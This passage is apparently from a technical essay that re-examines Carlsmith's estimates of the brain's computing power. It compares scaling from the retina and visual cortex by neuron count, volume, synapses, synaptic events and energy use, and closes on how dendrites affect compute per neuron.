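Carlsmith cites two studies of chimpanzee V1 whose neuron counts seem to differ by a factor of two, possibly because of a misreading. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports 658 million neurons by one method and 695 million by another, which Carlsmith takes as totals for both hemispheres. Collins and colleagues found 737 million in a single hemisphere. The 658 million came from flattened cortex and the 695 million from slices. Since the same piece of tissue can't be both flattened and sliced, each figure is probably for one hemisphere. That would put all three counts close together and give a chimpanzee about 1.3 to 1.5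 billion V1 neurons in total.

A chimpanzee's whole cortex has about 7.4 billion neurons, so its V1 has roughly a fifth of them. If human V1 had the same share of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, it would have just over 3 billion. This is probably too many, because *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes particularly large expansion in parts of the parietal and temporal cortex that combine different kinds of information, which would leave V1 with a smaller share. But the 1995 estimate would give a person only a fifth as many V1 neurons as a chimpanzee, which is hard to believe when the human brain is more than three times as heavy. A number between 1 and 2 billion seems more likely than either end of the range.

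Carlsmith found no good count of neurons in the whole visual cortex and uses a range of 1 to 10 billion. Ten billion would be more than 60% of the cortex's neurons, which Carlsmith also thinks looks high. Ribeiro and colleagues' occipital region would have about 5.4 billion neurons if its 33.3% share of cortical neurons applies to an average cortex. The visual cortex also extends into the temporal lobe, so the two regions aren't identical, but 5.4 billion is a reasonable central value.

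### From an image classifier to the brain

The estimate from the visual cortex starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten photographs a second. Some evidence supports comparing such a network with the visual cortex. Units in its early layers typically respond to edges at particular angles, as many V1 neurons do. In one experiment Carlsmith describes, Cadena and colleagues used an image classifier's internal activity to predict the spikes of monkey V1 neurons, and captured 51.6% of the variation that a model could in principle explain.

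Carlsmith then multiplies the classifier's compute by 10, 100 or 1,000, because the classifier is worse than a person in several ways. The factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input. The factor of 100 is the extra compute used by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he "basically just pulled" the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

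The other adjustment is for how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into recognising images. Dividing by that share, and by the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, gives the whole-brain figure:

whole-brain FLOP/s = classifier's FLOP/s × quality factor ÷ (share of visual cortex used × visual cortex's share of neurons)

| Case | FLOP/s after the quality factor | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the brain's neurons | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
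|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹¹ | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 10¹² | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 10¹³ | 0.3%, or 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The results span a factor of about 30,000. Three sources of variation multiply to give this range: 100 from the quality factor, about 33 from the share of the visual cortex used, and 10 from the uncertain neuron count. A lower neuron count gives a higher answer because the visual cortex is then a smaller part of the brain, which makes the multiplier larger.

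Carlsmith offers a rough check on the share of V1 used. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons, and the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In that half, the image explained about 28% on average, and the networks could predict about half of the explainable part. Multiplying these figures (0.5 × 28% × 0.5) gives 7%. Using 7% of V1 instead of 1% would lower the high case to between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶. But predicting a neuron's activity is not the same as performing its computation, so the 7% is a weak basis for estimating the share of processing.

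Choosing a different visual task can change the result much more. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture as well as naming them, uses 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2. Using it as the baseline would raise every figure in the table 300-fold, unless the share of the visual cortex assumed to perform the task rose too. That share probably should rise, since locating objects as well as naming them is a larger part of what vision does, but nobody knows by how much.

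Carlsmith concludes that getting well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the compute needed to match 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range, which ends at 10¹⁷, isn't far too low.

### Volume in place of neurons

The middle case shows how much the unit matters. With Ribeiro and colleagues' occipital region standing in for the visual cortex, 5.4 billion neurons are 6.3% of the brain's 86 billion:

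10¹² ÷ (1% × 6.3%) = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

By volume, the same region has 22.9% of the cortex's grey matter. If it also has 22.9% of the white matter, it makes up 18.7% of the brain, because the cortex is 82% of the brain's mass and brain tissue has nearly the same density everywhere:

10¹² ÷ (1% × 18.7%) = 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Replacing neurons with volume therefore lowers the middle estimate by a factor of three. The table also gives the result for the cortex alone, and for a version that leaves the white matter out of the visual cortex but not out of the brain:

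| What the estimate covers | Unit | Visual cortex's share | Middle estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex only | Neurons | 33.3% | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cortex only | Grey-matter volume | 22.9% | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole brain | Neurons | 6.3% | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Whole brain | Volume, with white matter | 18.7% | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole brain | Volume, visual grey matter only | 10.5% | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Scaling from the visual cortex to the whole cortex by volume gives an estimate about 1.5 times higher than scaling by neuron count, because the visual cortex is more densely packed with neurons than the rest. Volume gives the lower estimate for the whole brain, because the number of neurons in the cerebellum has a larger effect than the density differences within the cortex. The choice between neurons and volume therefore matters much less if the estimate excludes the cerebellum.

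An estimate from V1 changes even less. V1's grey matter has about 58 million neurons per gram, almost exactly the whole-brain average, so scaling by neurons or by mass gives nearly the same answer if V1's white matter is left out. V1 neurons are small for the cortex but much larger than granule cells, and the brain's average density happens to be close to V1's.

Volume does have the practical advantage that scanners can measure it in living people. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study of 486 people whose grey-matter volumes ranged only from 350 to 550 cubic centimetres. If researchers scaled by V1's measured volume, the tenfold uncertainty in its neuron count would no longer affect the estimate.

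The thousandfold spread from the retina includes scaling by synapses, so it is fairer to compare the threefold change with the retina's results for mass and neurons alone. With the retina's corrected weight and all its photoreceptors counted, scaling by mass gives a result eight or nine times as high as scaling by neurons, whereas from the visual cortex the result can be as little as a third as high. This is because the retina has more neurons per gram than the brain as a whole, while the visual cortex with its white matter has fewer.

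If we start from the visual cortex, it therefore matters less whether we scale by neurons or volume. But the regional compute figure is harder to defend, because Carlsmith had to guess how much of the region's work a classifier does.

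## Are synapses or energy use better measures?

Neuron count and volume are indirect measures of computing. Synapse count may better reflect the computation required, because most models of the brain do some arithmetic whenever a signal crosses a synapse. Energy use may better reflect how active the tissue is, because signalling uses energy. In Carlsmith's table for the retina, scaling by synapses gave factors of up to a million, while scaling by energy use gave about 4,000. The high synapse factors come largely from two doubtful counts, one for the retina and one for the whole brain.

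### Where a model spends its operations

In an artificial neural network, each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. Each unit then needs only an operation or two to turn its total into an output, so nearly all the operations in a unit with 1,000 inputs come from its connections. Meister suggested something similar for real brains in a conversation with Open Philanthropy. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit for the whole brain, and thought that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive was roughly the right approach, though he hadn't done the calculation.

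Synapses don't always account for most of the compute in models of spiking neurons. Carlsmith allows at least one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse. He adds a separate allowance for working out when the neuron fires, which takes operations at every time step, even when no spikes arrive. The table applies his figures to a cortical neuron with 9,200 synapses and a cerebellar granule cell with four, assuming that each synapse receives one spike a second. The last column treats all the cerebellum's neurons as granule cells.

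| Model of firing | Firing, FLOP/s per neuron | Cortical neuron, total FLOP/s | Granule cell, total FLOP/s | Cerebellum's compute, relative to the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, 10 ms steps | 100 | 9,300 | 104 | 0.05 |
| Izhikevich model, 1 ms steps | 10,000 | 19,200 | 10,004 | 2.2 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, 0.1 ms steps | 1,000,000 | 1,009,200 | 1,000,004 | 4.2 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. If a computer has to run it for every neuron, compute is almost proportional to neuron count, and the cerebellum needs four times as much compute as the cortex. With the simple unit, compute is almost proportional to synapse count, and the cerebellum needs very little. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require and treats the Izhikevich model as a decent default. With the Izhikevich model,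 neither neuron count nor synapse count works well for scaling.

The case for synapses therefore holds if simple models of firing are good enough, or if a computer has to update every synapse at every time step instead of waiting for spikes. Carlsmith calculates that one operation per synapse per millisecond would come to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain, far more than all but the most detailed models of firing would add.

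### Synapses in the cortex

Synapses start to decay soon after death, and they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the human neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex, has about 150 trillion synapses. That is about 9,200 per neuron using the 2009 count of 16.3 billion cortical neurons, or about 7,100 using the 21 billion that some slice counts give.

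A more recent map provides a check on these figures. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. Software found roughly 150 million synapses in the block, which contained about 16,000 neurons, or about 9,400 synapses per neuron. Many of these belong to cells whose bodies lie outside the block, but cells inside it also have synapses elsewhere, so the ratio should be about right.

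Scaling this block up to the whole cortex gives different synapse counts depending on the unit. Scaling by neurons, with 9,400 synapses for each of 16.3 billion cells, gives about 150 trillion, the same as Pakkenberg's estimate. The block's density of 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre gives only 50 to 80 trillion for a grey matter volume of 350 to 550 cubic centimetres. The volume figure is probably too low because the block included some white matter, but even a synapse count for the cortex depends on the method used to extrapolate it from a small sample.

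The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reconstructed a similar volume of a mouse's brain and found 500 million synapses and more than 200,000 cells. The Allen Institute, which took part in the project, puts the number of neurons at about 84,000, or about 6,000 synapses per neuron. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has three times as many synapses as the human sample, although each neuron has fewer. Laboratories prepare and analyse tissue differently, which may explain some of the gap, but synapse density seems to vary too much across species for volume to stand in for synapse count.

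### Synapses in the cerebellum

Nobody has mapped a whole human cerebellum at this resolution, but we can estimate its number of synapses from its cell types. A granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs. If all 69 billion cerebellar neurons were granule cells, they would receive about 0.3 trillion such inputs in total.

Purkinje cells are far rarer, but each receives far more inputs. Humans have an estimated 15 million to 30 million of them, and textbook figures for the inputs to each one range from about 200,000 to a million. Multiplying these ranges gives 3 trillion to 30 trillion synapses. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are therefore on cells that make up less than a thousandth of its neurons. The estimate omits the inputs to several kinds of local neuron, but those inputs would have to outnumber all the counted synapses several times over for the cerebellum to have as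 many synapses as the cortex.

| Region | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Synapses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 9,200 | 150 trillion | Pakkenberg and colleagues |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 50 to 440 | 3 to 30 trillion | Inputs per cell × number of cells |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.7 to 7 trillion | Assumed inputs per cell |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 1,800 to 2,200 | 150 to 190 trillion | Sum of the regions |
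| Retina | 110 million | 9 | 1 billion | Sarpeshkar, basis unclear |

The whole-brain total in the table is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A textbook he quotes gets that range by assuming that every neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. But four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the average neuron has a few hundred synapses at most. For the brain to have 1,000 trillion synapses, cortical neurons would need roughly 60,000 each, six times as many as the human map shows. Carlsmith also cites two estimates that are nearer to the table's total, 240 trillion from Sarpeshkar and 180 to 320 trillion from the research group AI Impacts.

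The cerebellum has between 2% and 17% of the brain's synapses, 10% of its mass and 80% of its neurons. An average cerebellar neuron has between 1/190 and 1/21 as many synapses as an average cortical neuron. Scaling by mass assumes that a cerebellar neuron needs 1/34 as much compute as a cortical one, which is within that range. So if compute is proportional to synapses, mass is a much better guide than neuron count to how the cortex and cerebellum compare.

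### A better count for the retina

Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses for the retina looks very low. It can be checked against *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and colleagues, 2025), which maps a block from near the centre of a 52-year-old organ donor's fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The block is 180 by 180 by 150 micrometres. It spans most of the retina's thickness but only 0.027 mm² of its surface, and contains about 368,000 synapses.

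The University of Washington's *Map reveals wiring in the human eye for best vision* describes the map as covering roughly 3,000 neurons, but about 600 of these are glia. The rest are 337 photoreceptors, 599 ganglion cells and the intermediate neurons between them: 268 horizontal cells, 912 bipolar cells and 293 amacrine cells. Excluding photoreceptors, the block has 178 synapses per neuron.

The total for the whole retina depends on how one scales up from the block:

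| Unit | In the block | In the whole retina | Synapses in the whole retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganglion cells | 599 | 1 million | 0.6 billion |
| Neurons other than photoreceptors | 2,072 | 10 million | 1.8 billion |
| Area | 0.027 mm² | 1,094 to 1,363 mm² | 15 to 19 billion |

The estimate by ganglion cells is almost certainly too low. About 90% of the ganglion cells in the block are midget cells, which can carry signals from a single cone. Ganglion cells farther from the fovea collect signals from many photoreceptors and should have more synapses each. The estimate by area is probably too high, because cells are unusually dense in the fovea. The block has about 22,000 ganglion cells per square millimetre, while the whole retina averages fewer than 1,000.

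Some evidence supports the upper half of the range, however. In *Eyewire II*, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) detected 6.5 million synaptic ribbons in nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina. Ribbons keep packets of transmitter ready for release, and those in the mouse map mostly belong to bipolar cells. Each usually faces two receiving cells, so there are about 13 million connections per square millimetre. The foveal block has 14 million, although mice have no fovea, and the mouse figure doesn't yet include the synapses made by amacrine cells. The figure of 10 million non-photoreceptor neurons may also be too low, since an endnote in Carlsmith's report gives "tens of millions".

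The software's mistakes matter much less than the choice of unit. When checked against synapses that people had marked by hand, the software found 94% of the connections at bipolar cells' ribbons, and 89% of those it reported were real. It did worse on the amacrine cells that Kim and colleagues checked, where only 76% of the reported synapses were real. A bigger concern is that the fovea may not be typical. *Approaching a connectome of the human foveal retina*, the published version of the work by Kim, Packer and colleagues, sorts the fovea's ganglion cells into 13 types, compared with about 20 in the outer retina.

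A range of 2 to 19 billion synapses seems reasonable, and Sarpeshkar's figure of one billion is below it. Using this range and the lower total for the brain reduces the synapse scaling factor from 100,000–1,000,000 to about 8,000–100,000. The bottom of the new range is close to the corrected factor for mass, 7,000–9,000. Much of the thousandfold disagreement between units in Carlsmith's table therefore came from poor synapse counts.

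### Not all synapses are alike

Scaling by synapse count, even an exact one, assumes that every synapse does the same amount of computation. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* examined synapses between cells of a single type in mouse V1. Their sizes fitted a pattern of two classes plus continuous variation. Larger synapses are generally stronger, but electron microscopy doesn't show strength directly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that electron microscopy captures little about the molecules that determine synaptic strength.

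Differences in synaptic strength don't affect the compute budget by themselves, because a computer takes as long to multiply by a small number as by a large one. They matter if a program can leave out the weakest synapses or replace several with one. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that one neuron usually makes a single synapse on another, but in rare cases makes about 50. A program could represent those 50 with a single number, as long as their positions on the dendrites don't matter.

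Synapses are also unreliable, since a spike often arrives without releasing any transmitter. Meister thinks the brain uses many neurons to represent the same quantity because a single neuron can't do it robustly. Silicon doesn't have this problem, so a program might need only a fraction of the connections. If some regions rely on more duplication than others, a synapse count will overstate how much compute those regions need.

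A synapse count can also leave out gap junctions, which let electric current pass directly from one neuron to the next. *Analysis of rod/cone gap junctions from the reconstruction of mouse photoreceptor terminals* warns that these are hard to identify and may be missing from large electron-microscope maps. Kim and colleagues had to search for them separately, and found 1,141 contacts between cones that probably contain them. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Open Philanthropy that a model can update a gap junction at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, one gap junction would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second.

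### Counting spikes through synapses

Meister's suggestion includes how often synapses are used as well as how many there are:

spikes through synapses per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

The firing rate is at least as uncertain as the synapse count. Recordings from living brains give rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but they may favour active cells, which are easier to find. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's V1 hardly fire. The brain's energy supply also limits the average rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

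Carlsmith settles on a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which with his synapse range gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, uses 0.7, which implies 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ with the same synapse range. Martins and colleagues (2012) treated different types of neuron in different regions separately and got 4 × 10¹⁵, which is above Carlsmith's range. With the lower synapse total calculated above, Carlsmith's firing rates give 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.9 × 10¹⁴.

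The same measure is hard to apply to the retina because most of its synapses release transmitter without spikes. Photoreceptors and most bipolar cells release it continuously, at a rate that varies with the cell's voltage. Photoreceptors release the most in darkness. Counting spikes would miss nearly all of this signalling and make the retina look almost idle, except for its ganglion cells and some amacrine cells.

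One way round this is to count an update instead of a spike whenever a model would have to recalculate a continuous signal. The salamander network makes 100 predictions a second, so suppose that each retinal synapse needs 100 updates a second:

| Unit | Retina | Whole brain | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2 to 19 billion | 150 to 190 trillion | 8,000 to 100,000 |
| Synaptic events per second | 0.2 to 1.9 trillion | 15 to 190 trillion | 8 to 950 |

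The second factor is 100 to 1,000 times lower than the first. By this measure, a retinal synapse is far more active than an average synapse in the brain, so assigning both the same compute makes the whole-brain estimate much too high. Scaling the salamander network's 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina by synapses gives 8 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. Scaling it by synaptic events gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, which is entirely within Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

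The choice of 100 updates is debatable. Sarpeshkar assumed 12, which would raise the lower factor about eightfold. A model that recalculated a synapse only when its signal changed noticeably might need even fewer.

Scaling by synaptic events also brings the functional method very close to the mechanistic one. Multiplying the brain's synaptic events per second by a number of operations per event gives an estimate without the retina, though the retina still provides a figure for operations per event. Dividing the salamander network's 10¹³ FLOP/s by 0.2 to 1.9 trillion events per second gives about 5 to 50 operations per event, which falls within Carlsmith's mechanistic budget of 1 to 100. This is mildly reassuring, though it depends on his guess that 2,500 ganglion cells can share a network. With Moravec's 10⁹ calculations per second, the retina would need only one operation for every 200 to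 1,900 events, so Moravec's programs must have skipped most of what the synapses do.

### Energy as a measure of activity

Synapse counts don't measure activity, and nobody knows the firing rates of most regions well. Energy use might reflect both synapse count and firing rate, because transmitting a spike across a synapse uses energy, and scanners can measure how much sugar or oxygen a region uses in a living person. If every synaptic event used the same amount of energy and nothing else used any, energy use would be exactly proportional to the number of synaptic events.

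Herculano-Houzel's averages for glucose use per neuron are 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ micromoles a minute in the cortex, 0.87 × 10⁻⁹ in the cerebellum and 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ across the whole brain. Multiplying these averages by the human neuron counts gives an approximate energy budget for each region, which can be compared with the other units:

| Region | Share of neurons | Share of mass | Share of synapses | Share of energy |
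|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 19% | 82% | 80% to 97% | 51%, grey matter only |
| Cerebellum | 80% | 10% | 2% to 17% | 13% |
| Rest of the brain | under 1% | 8% | under 5% | 36%, with the cortex's white matter |

Carlsmith puts the cerebellum's share of energy a little lower, at under 10%. Either way, the cerebellum is a small part of the brain by energy use, as it is by mass and synapses. Its share of energy is small because a gram of cerebellum uses roughly as much energy as a gram of cortical grey matter, despite having 20 times as many neurons. The averages imply about 0.35 micromoles of glucose a minute for each gram of cortical grey matter and 0.39 for each gram of cerebellum. This difference means little, because the cerebellar average varies by about 40% between species, and Howarth and colleagues' 2012 model suggests that the cortex uses more per gram.

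Scaling by energy to cover the whole brain would roughly double an estimate for the cortex's grey matter and raise an estimate for the cerebellum about eightfold. The factors by mass are 1.2 for the cortex and 9.8 for the cerebellum. The cortex's factor is higher by energy mainly because that scaling starts from the grey matter alone, leaving out the white matter, which uses energy but probably does little computing.

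Energy use per neuron is nearly fixed across mammals, but by the two maps, a human cortical neuron has about one and a half times as many synapses as a mouse one. Each human synapse must therefore use less energy on average, because it is weaker or used less often. Herculano-Houzel describes an experiment on neurons grown in a dish, in which those with more synapses had weaker ones and their firing rate stayed the same. If this also happens in living brains, scaling by synapses overestimates the compute of neurons with many inputs. However, energy use per neuron is nearly fixed only when comparing the same brain structure across species, so it can't justify assigning the same compute to every neuron in one brain.

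### What the energy pays for

Energy use is still a poor measure of computing because regions use energy for different things. A neuron uses energy to pump ions across its membrane and maintain its voltage, even when it receives no signals. In Howarth and colleagues' model, this accounts for 20% of the energy used for signalling in the cerebral cortex and 54% in the cerebellar cortex, which has billions of small cells to maintain. Subtracting it would reduce the cerebellum's energy use from a quarter of the cerebral cortex's to about a seventh.

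Much of the rest goes on sending signals. In the model, spikes use 21% of the cortex's signalling energy, and they have to travel along axons whether their targets are near or far. A computer can copy a number within its memory without any floating-point arithmetic. Some of the energy in white matter doesn't go to neurons. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, neurons account for 96% of energy use in the cortex's grey matter but only 68% in its white matter.

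Energy use also changes little with what a person is doing. Herculano-Houzel cites measurements in which visual stimulation raised energy production in the human visual cortex by 8% to 12%, and touch raised energy use in the area that processes touch by 5%. Anaesthesia that causes unconsciousness reduces the brain's energy use by about 45%, so more than half continues when the person can't see, think or act. Some of that may be useful computing, such as controlling the body, but much of it is probably upkeep.

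The retina is an even clearer case. Sarpeshkar's estimate of its power is based on rods in the dark, when a steady current flows into them and they must keep pumping the ions back out. Bright light shuts off most of that current, so rods use the least energy then. A scaling factor based on the retina's power in daylight would therefore be higher than the 4,300 based on its power in darkness, even though the retina's task in daylight is, if anything, harder.

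Using Sarpeshkar's estimate of 3.4 milliwatts for the retina and the corrected synapse counts, the retina uses 2 to 22 times as much power per synapse as the brain. This is consistent with retinal synapses being more active, but the difference is much smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold difference in synaptic events. Either 100 updates a second is too high an estimate, or a small continuous change in transmitter release uses far less energy than a spike. We can't tell which from the energy figures alone.

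### Drexler's share of neural activity

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, used activity in a different way in 2019. Drexler wanted to know whether a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's basic capacity. Instead of counting the cells or synapses in a region, he compared programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the share of the brain's "immediate neural activity" that similar human tasks might take up. The formula is:

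whole-brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s ÷ task's share of the brain's activity

For instance, if a program uses 10¹¹ FLOP/s and the same task takes 1% of a person's brain activity, the whole brain would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. Drexler's comparisons all suggested that a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine has 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

An advantage of this method is that a task doesn't have to use a whole region. Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex recognises objects, and also needed a neuron count for the visual cortex. Drexler's shares combine these into one number, but they are rough judgements, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure them.

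The small rise in energy use during stimulation shows why. Suppose the visual cortex uses 10% of the brain's energy and looking at pictures raises its consumption by a tenth. The task's share is 10% if we count all the region's activity, but only 1% if we count just the increase. Counting just the increase therefore makes the whole-brain estimate ten times higher. This would be wrong if the resting visual cortex is already doing work that recognition depends on, such as predicting what the eyes will see next, but counting all the activity would be wrong if most of the energy goes on upkeep or other visual tasks.

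## Can regions with different circuits share one compute figure?

The retina, the cerebellum and the cortex connect their neurons in very different ways, but one figure for compute per unit could still fit all three, because two programs can do quite different things with the same number of operations. Some differences between regions should raise the compute a neuron needs, while others should only change what the computer does.

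### How the circuits differ

Plasticity, in the table, means lasting change in neurons and synapses as a result of experience.

| | Retina | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of signals | Almost all one way, towards the optic nerve | Mostly one way, from granule cells to Purkinje cells | Loops within and between areas |
| Feedback | Little | Some, through local neurons | Extensive |
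| Inputs per neuron | About 20 to 170 on average | Four for a granule cell, 200,000 to a million for a Purkinje cell | About 9,200 on average |
| Plasticity | Adjusts to light and contrast | Learns movements | Learns many kinds of task |
| Cell types | About 100 | Few, and mostly granule cells | Many, with no complete list |

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. The retina has so little feedback that a model without it does pretty well, whereas cortical areas constantly send signals back to one another. In a computer, though, a feedback connection takes one multiplication and one addition, like any other. Batty's network for the primate retina already has such connections, because each unit receives the previous outputs of its own layer. The layer sizes Carlsmith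 lists imply that these connections account for only about 9% of the network's operations. Feedback can even reduce computation, because it lets a network retain information about earlier images. The salamander network has no such memory, so it reprocesses the last 400 milliseconds of images for each of its 100 predictions a second.

The extra compute is more likely to come from timing. Baccus suggested that feedback in the cortex might produce oscillations in which a spike's timing matters to the millisecond, while his retina network averages firing over 10 milliseconds. A model that recalculates everything at each step would then need ten times as many steps for the cortex as for the retina. He expected that a model could track timing without simulating the cells in detail. Precise timing can also matter outside the cortex. Carlsmith mentions neurons in the owl's hearing system that respond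 to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, though he thinks such cases may be rare.

The number of inputs is a clearer reason for neurons to differ. An average cortical neuron has roughly 50 to 500 times as many synapses as an average retinal one. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* gives a count well above the cortical average, 15,000 to 30,000, for pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex. Extra synapses can raise compute per neuron without raising compute per synapse. However, retinal synapses are probably much more active, which offsets part of the difference.

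Plasticity should also add compute. The retina adapts to its surroundings over seconds or minutes, but Meister told Open Philanthropy that researchers had looked for more sophisticated learning there, such as storing images, and hadn't found it. He thought a model with three variables could capture about 80% of the retina's adaptation to light, using little compute compared with the rest of the circuit. A figure from the retina therefore leaves out nearly all the compute needed for learning.

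Carlsmith's examples suggest that learning adds only modestly to the compute. Most artificial neural networks learn through a backward pass that takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which roughly doubles the total. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the total by 2 to 30. Some changes are too slow to add much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a much larger allowance, because the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which outnumber its synapses. But the cortex and the cerebellum both learn, so even a large allowance might raise both estimates by a similar factor and leave their ratio about the same.

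A greater variety of cell types mostly means different compute, not more. A program with 100 types of unit takes longer to write than one with ten, but it still runs only one type's equations for each unit. Baccus made a similar point about neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. A cell needs elaborate machinery to make and detect them, while a program can represent 20 of them with 20 numbers. Variety could still increase compute indirectly. Meister thought a retinal model could treat many similar cells as a group, and that shortcut would save less compute in a region whose cells have less in common.

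### Reasons to expect similar compute

Meister did not consider the retina particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. It probably has about 100 cell types, uses almost every known neurotransmitter, and has intricate local wiring. He was willing to scale up from it to get an upper limit on the whole brain's compute. He accepted that other regions might rely on complex chemical computations inside cells, which would need much more complicated models, but he preferred to start with the simplest explanation and add to it only if the evidence forced him to.

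Although the retina's wiring is complex, scaling up from it doesn't give an upper limit on the brain's compute, because the rest of the brain could be more complex still. Meister also preferred to scale by the number of spikes arriving at synapses, so his sympathy for scaling doesn't necessarily extend to scaling by neuron count or mass.

Baccus was more cautious. When asked whether retinal and cortical neurons would need similar compute, he said "maybe", and he thought a comparison by volume might work. He pointed out that the retina does many things that researchers once thought happened first in the cortex. Both probably represent scenes efficiently with few active cells, adjust to changing inputs, and remove some of the repetition in their signals. The parallels between image classifiers and the visual cortex also suggest that the methods used to model the retina might work for the cortex.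 This is good evidence about what kind of model to build, but weaker evidence about how large it should be, because networks of the same kind can have a thousand units or a billion.

Moravec and Drexler suspected that the retina computes more densely than most of the brain, in which case scaling by volume gives too high an estimate. In his 1998 replies to Hanson and Sandberg, Moravec reasoned that evolution may have perfected the retina more than the average neural structure because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. But he also suggested that evolution may have had more freedom to find better designs in the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent. Drexler presumed that a typical volume of brain has less activity than the same volume of active retina. Energy use supports him slightly, since the retina, at its corrected weight, uses up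 to about twice as much power per gram as the brain.

Another concern is that researchers have modelled the retina successfully because it is easy, and that harder regions would need more compute. Carlsmith considers this possible, but also finds it plausible that the retina's position makes it easier to study. Scientists can control the inputs or measure the outputs at the edges of the nervous system, but in the middle of the brain, as Meister noted, they often don't know which features of the spikes matter. That makes a region harder to study without increasing the compute needed to run it.

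Fruit flies provide a more direct test. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of an entire fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple type that adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, whole-brain fly models reproduce the known behaviour of particular circuits. A single neuron model that needs little compute can therefore work for regions with very different wiring, at least for those circuits. Nobody has shown that it can reproduce everything a fly's brain does.

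### A cortical neuron as a deep network

The strongest evidence against a shared figure comes from dendrites, the branches that carry inputs to a neuron's cell body. When several nearby inputs arrive at a branch together, its response can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. One cause is the NMDA receptor, a channel that responds to glutamate but opens fully only when the membrane around it is already partly excited.

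Older work suggested that this adds little compute. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Poirazi and Mel, who needed a network with at least two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. The first layer represented the neuron's branches and the second its cell body. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five branch units per cell. Meister described a simpler version, with one unit for the cell body and lower dendrites and another for the dendrites at the top of the cell. This version only doubles the compute.

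The first chapter of *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) supports the opposite view. It describes a network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate a detailed neuron model. To predict spikes to the nearest millisecond, the network needed five to eight layers, mainly because of how NMDA receptors interact with the shape of the dendrites.

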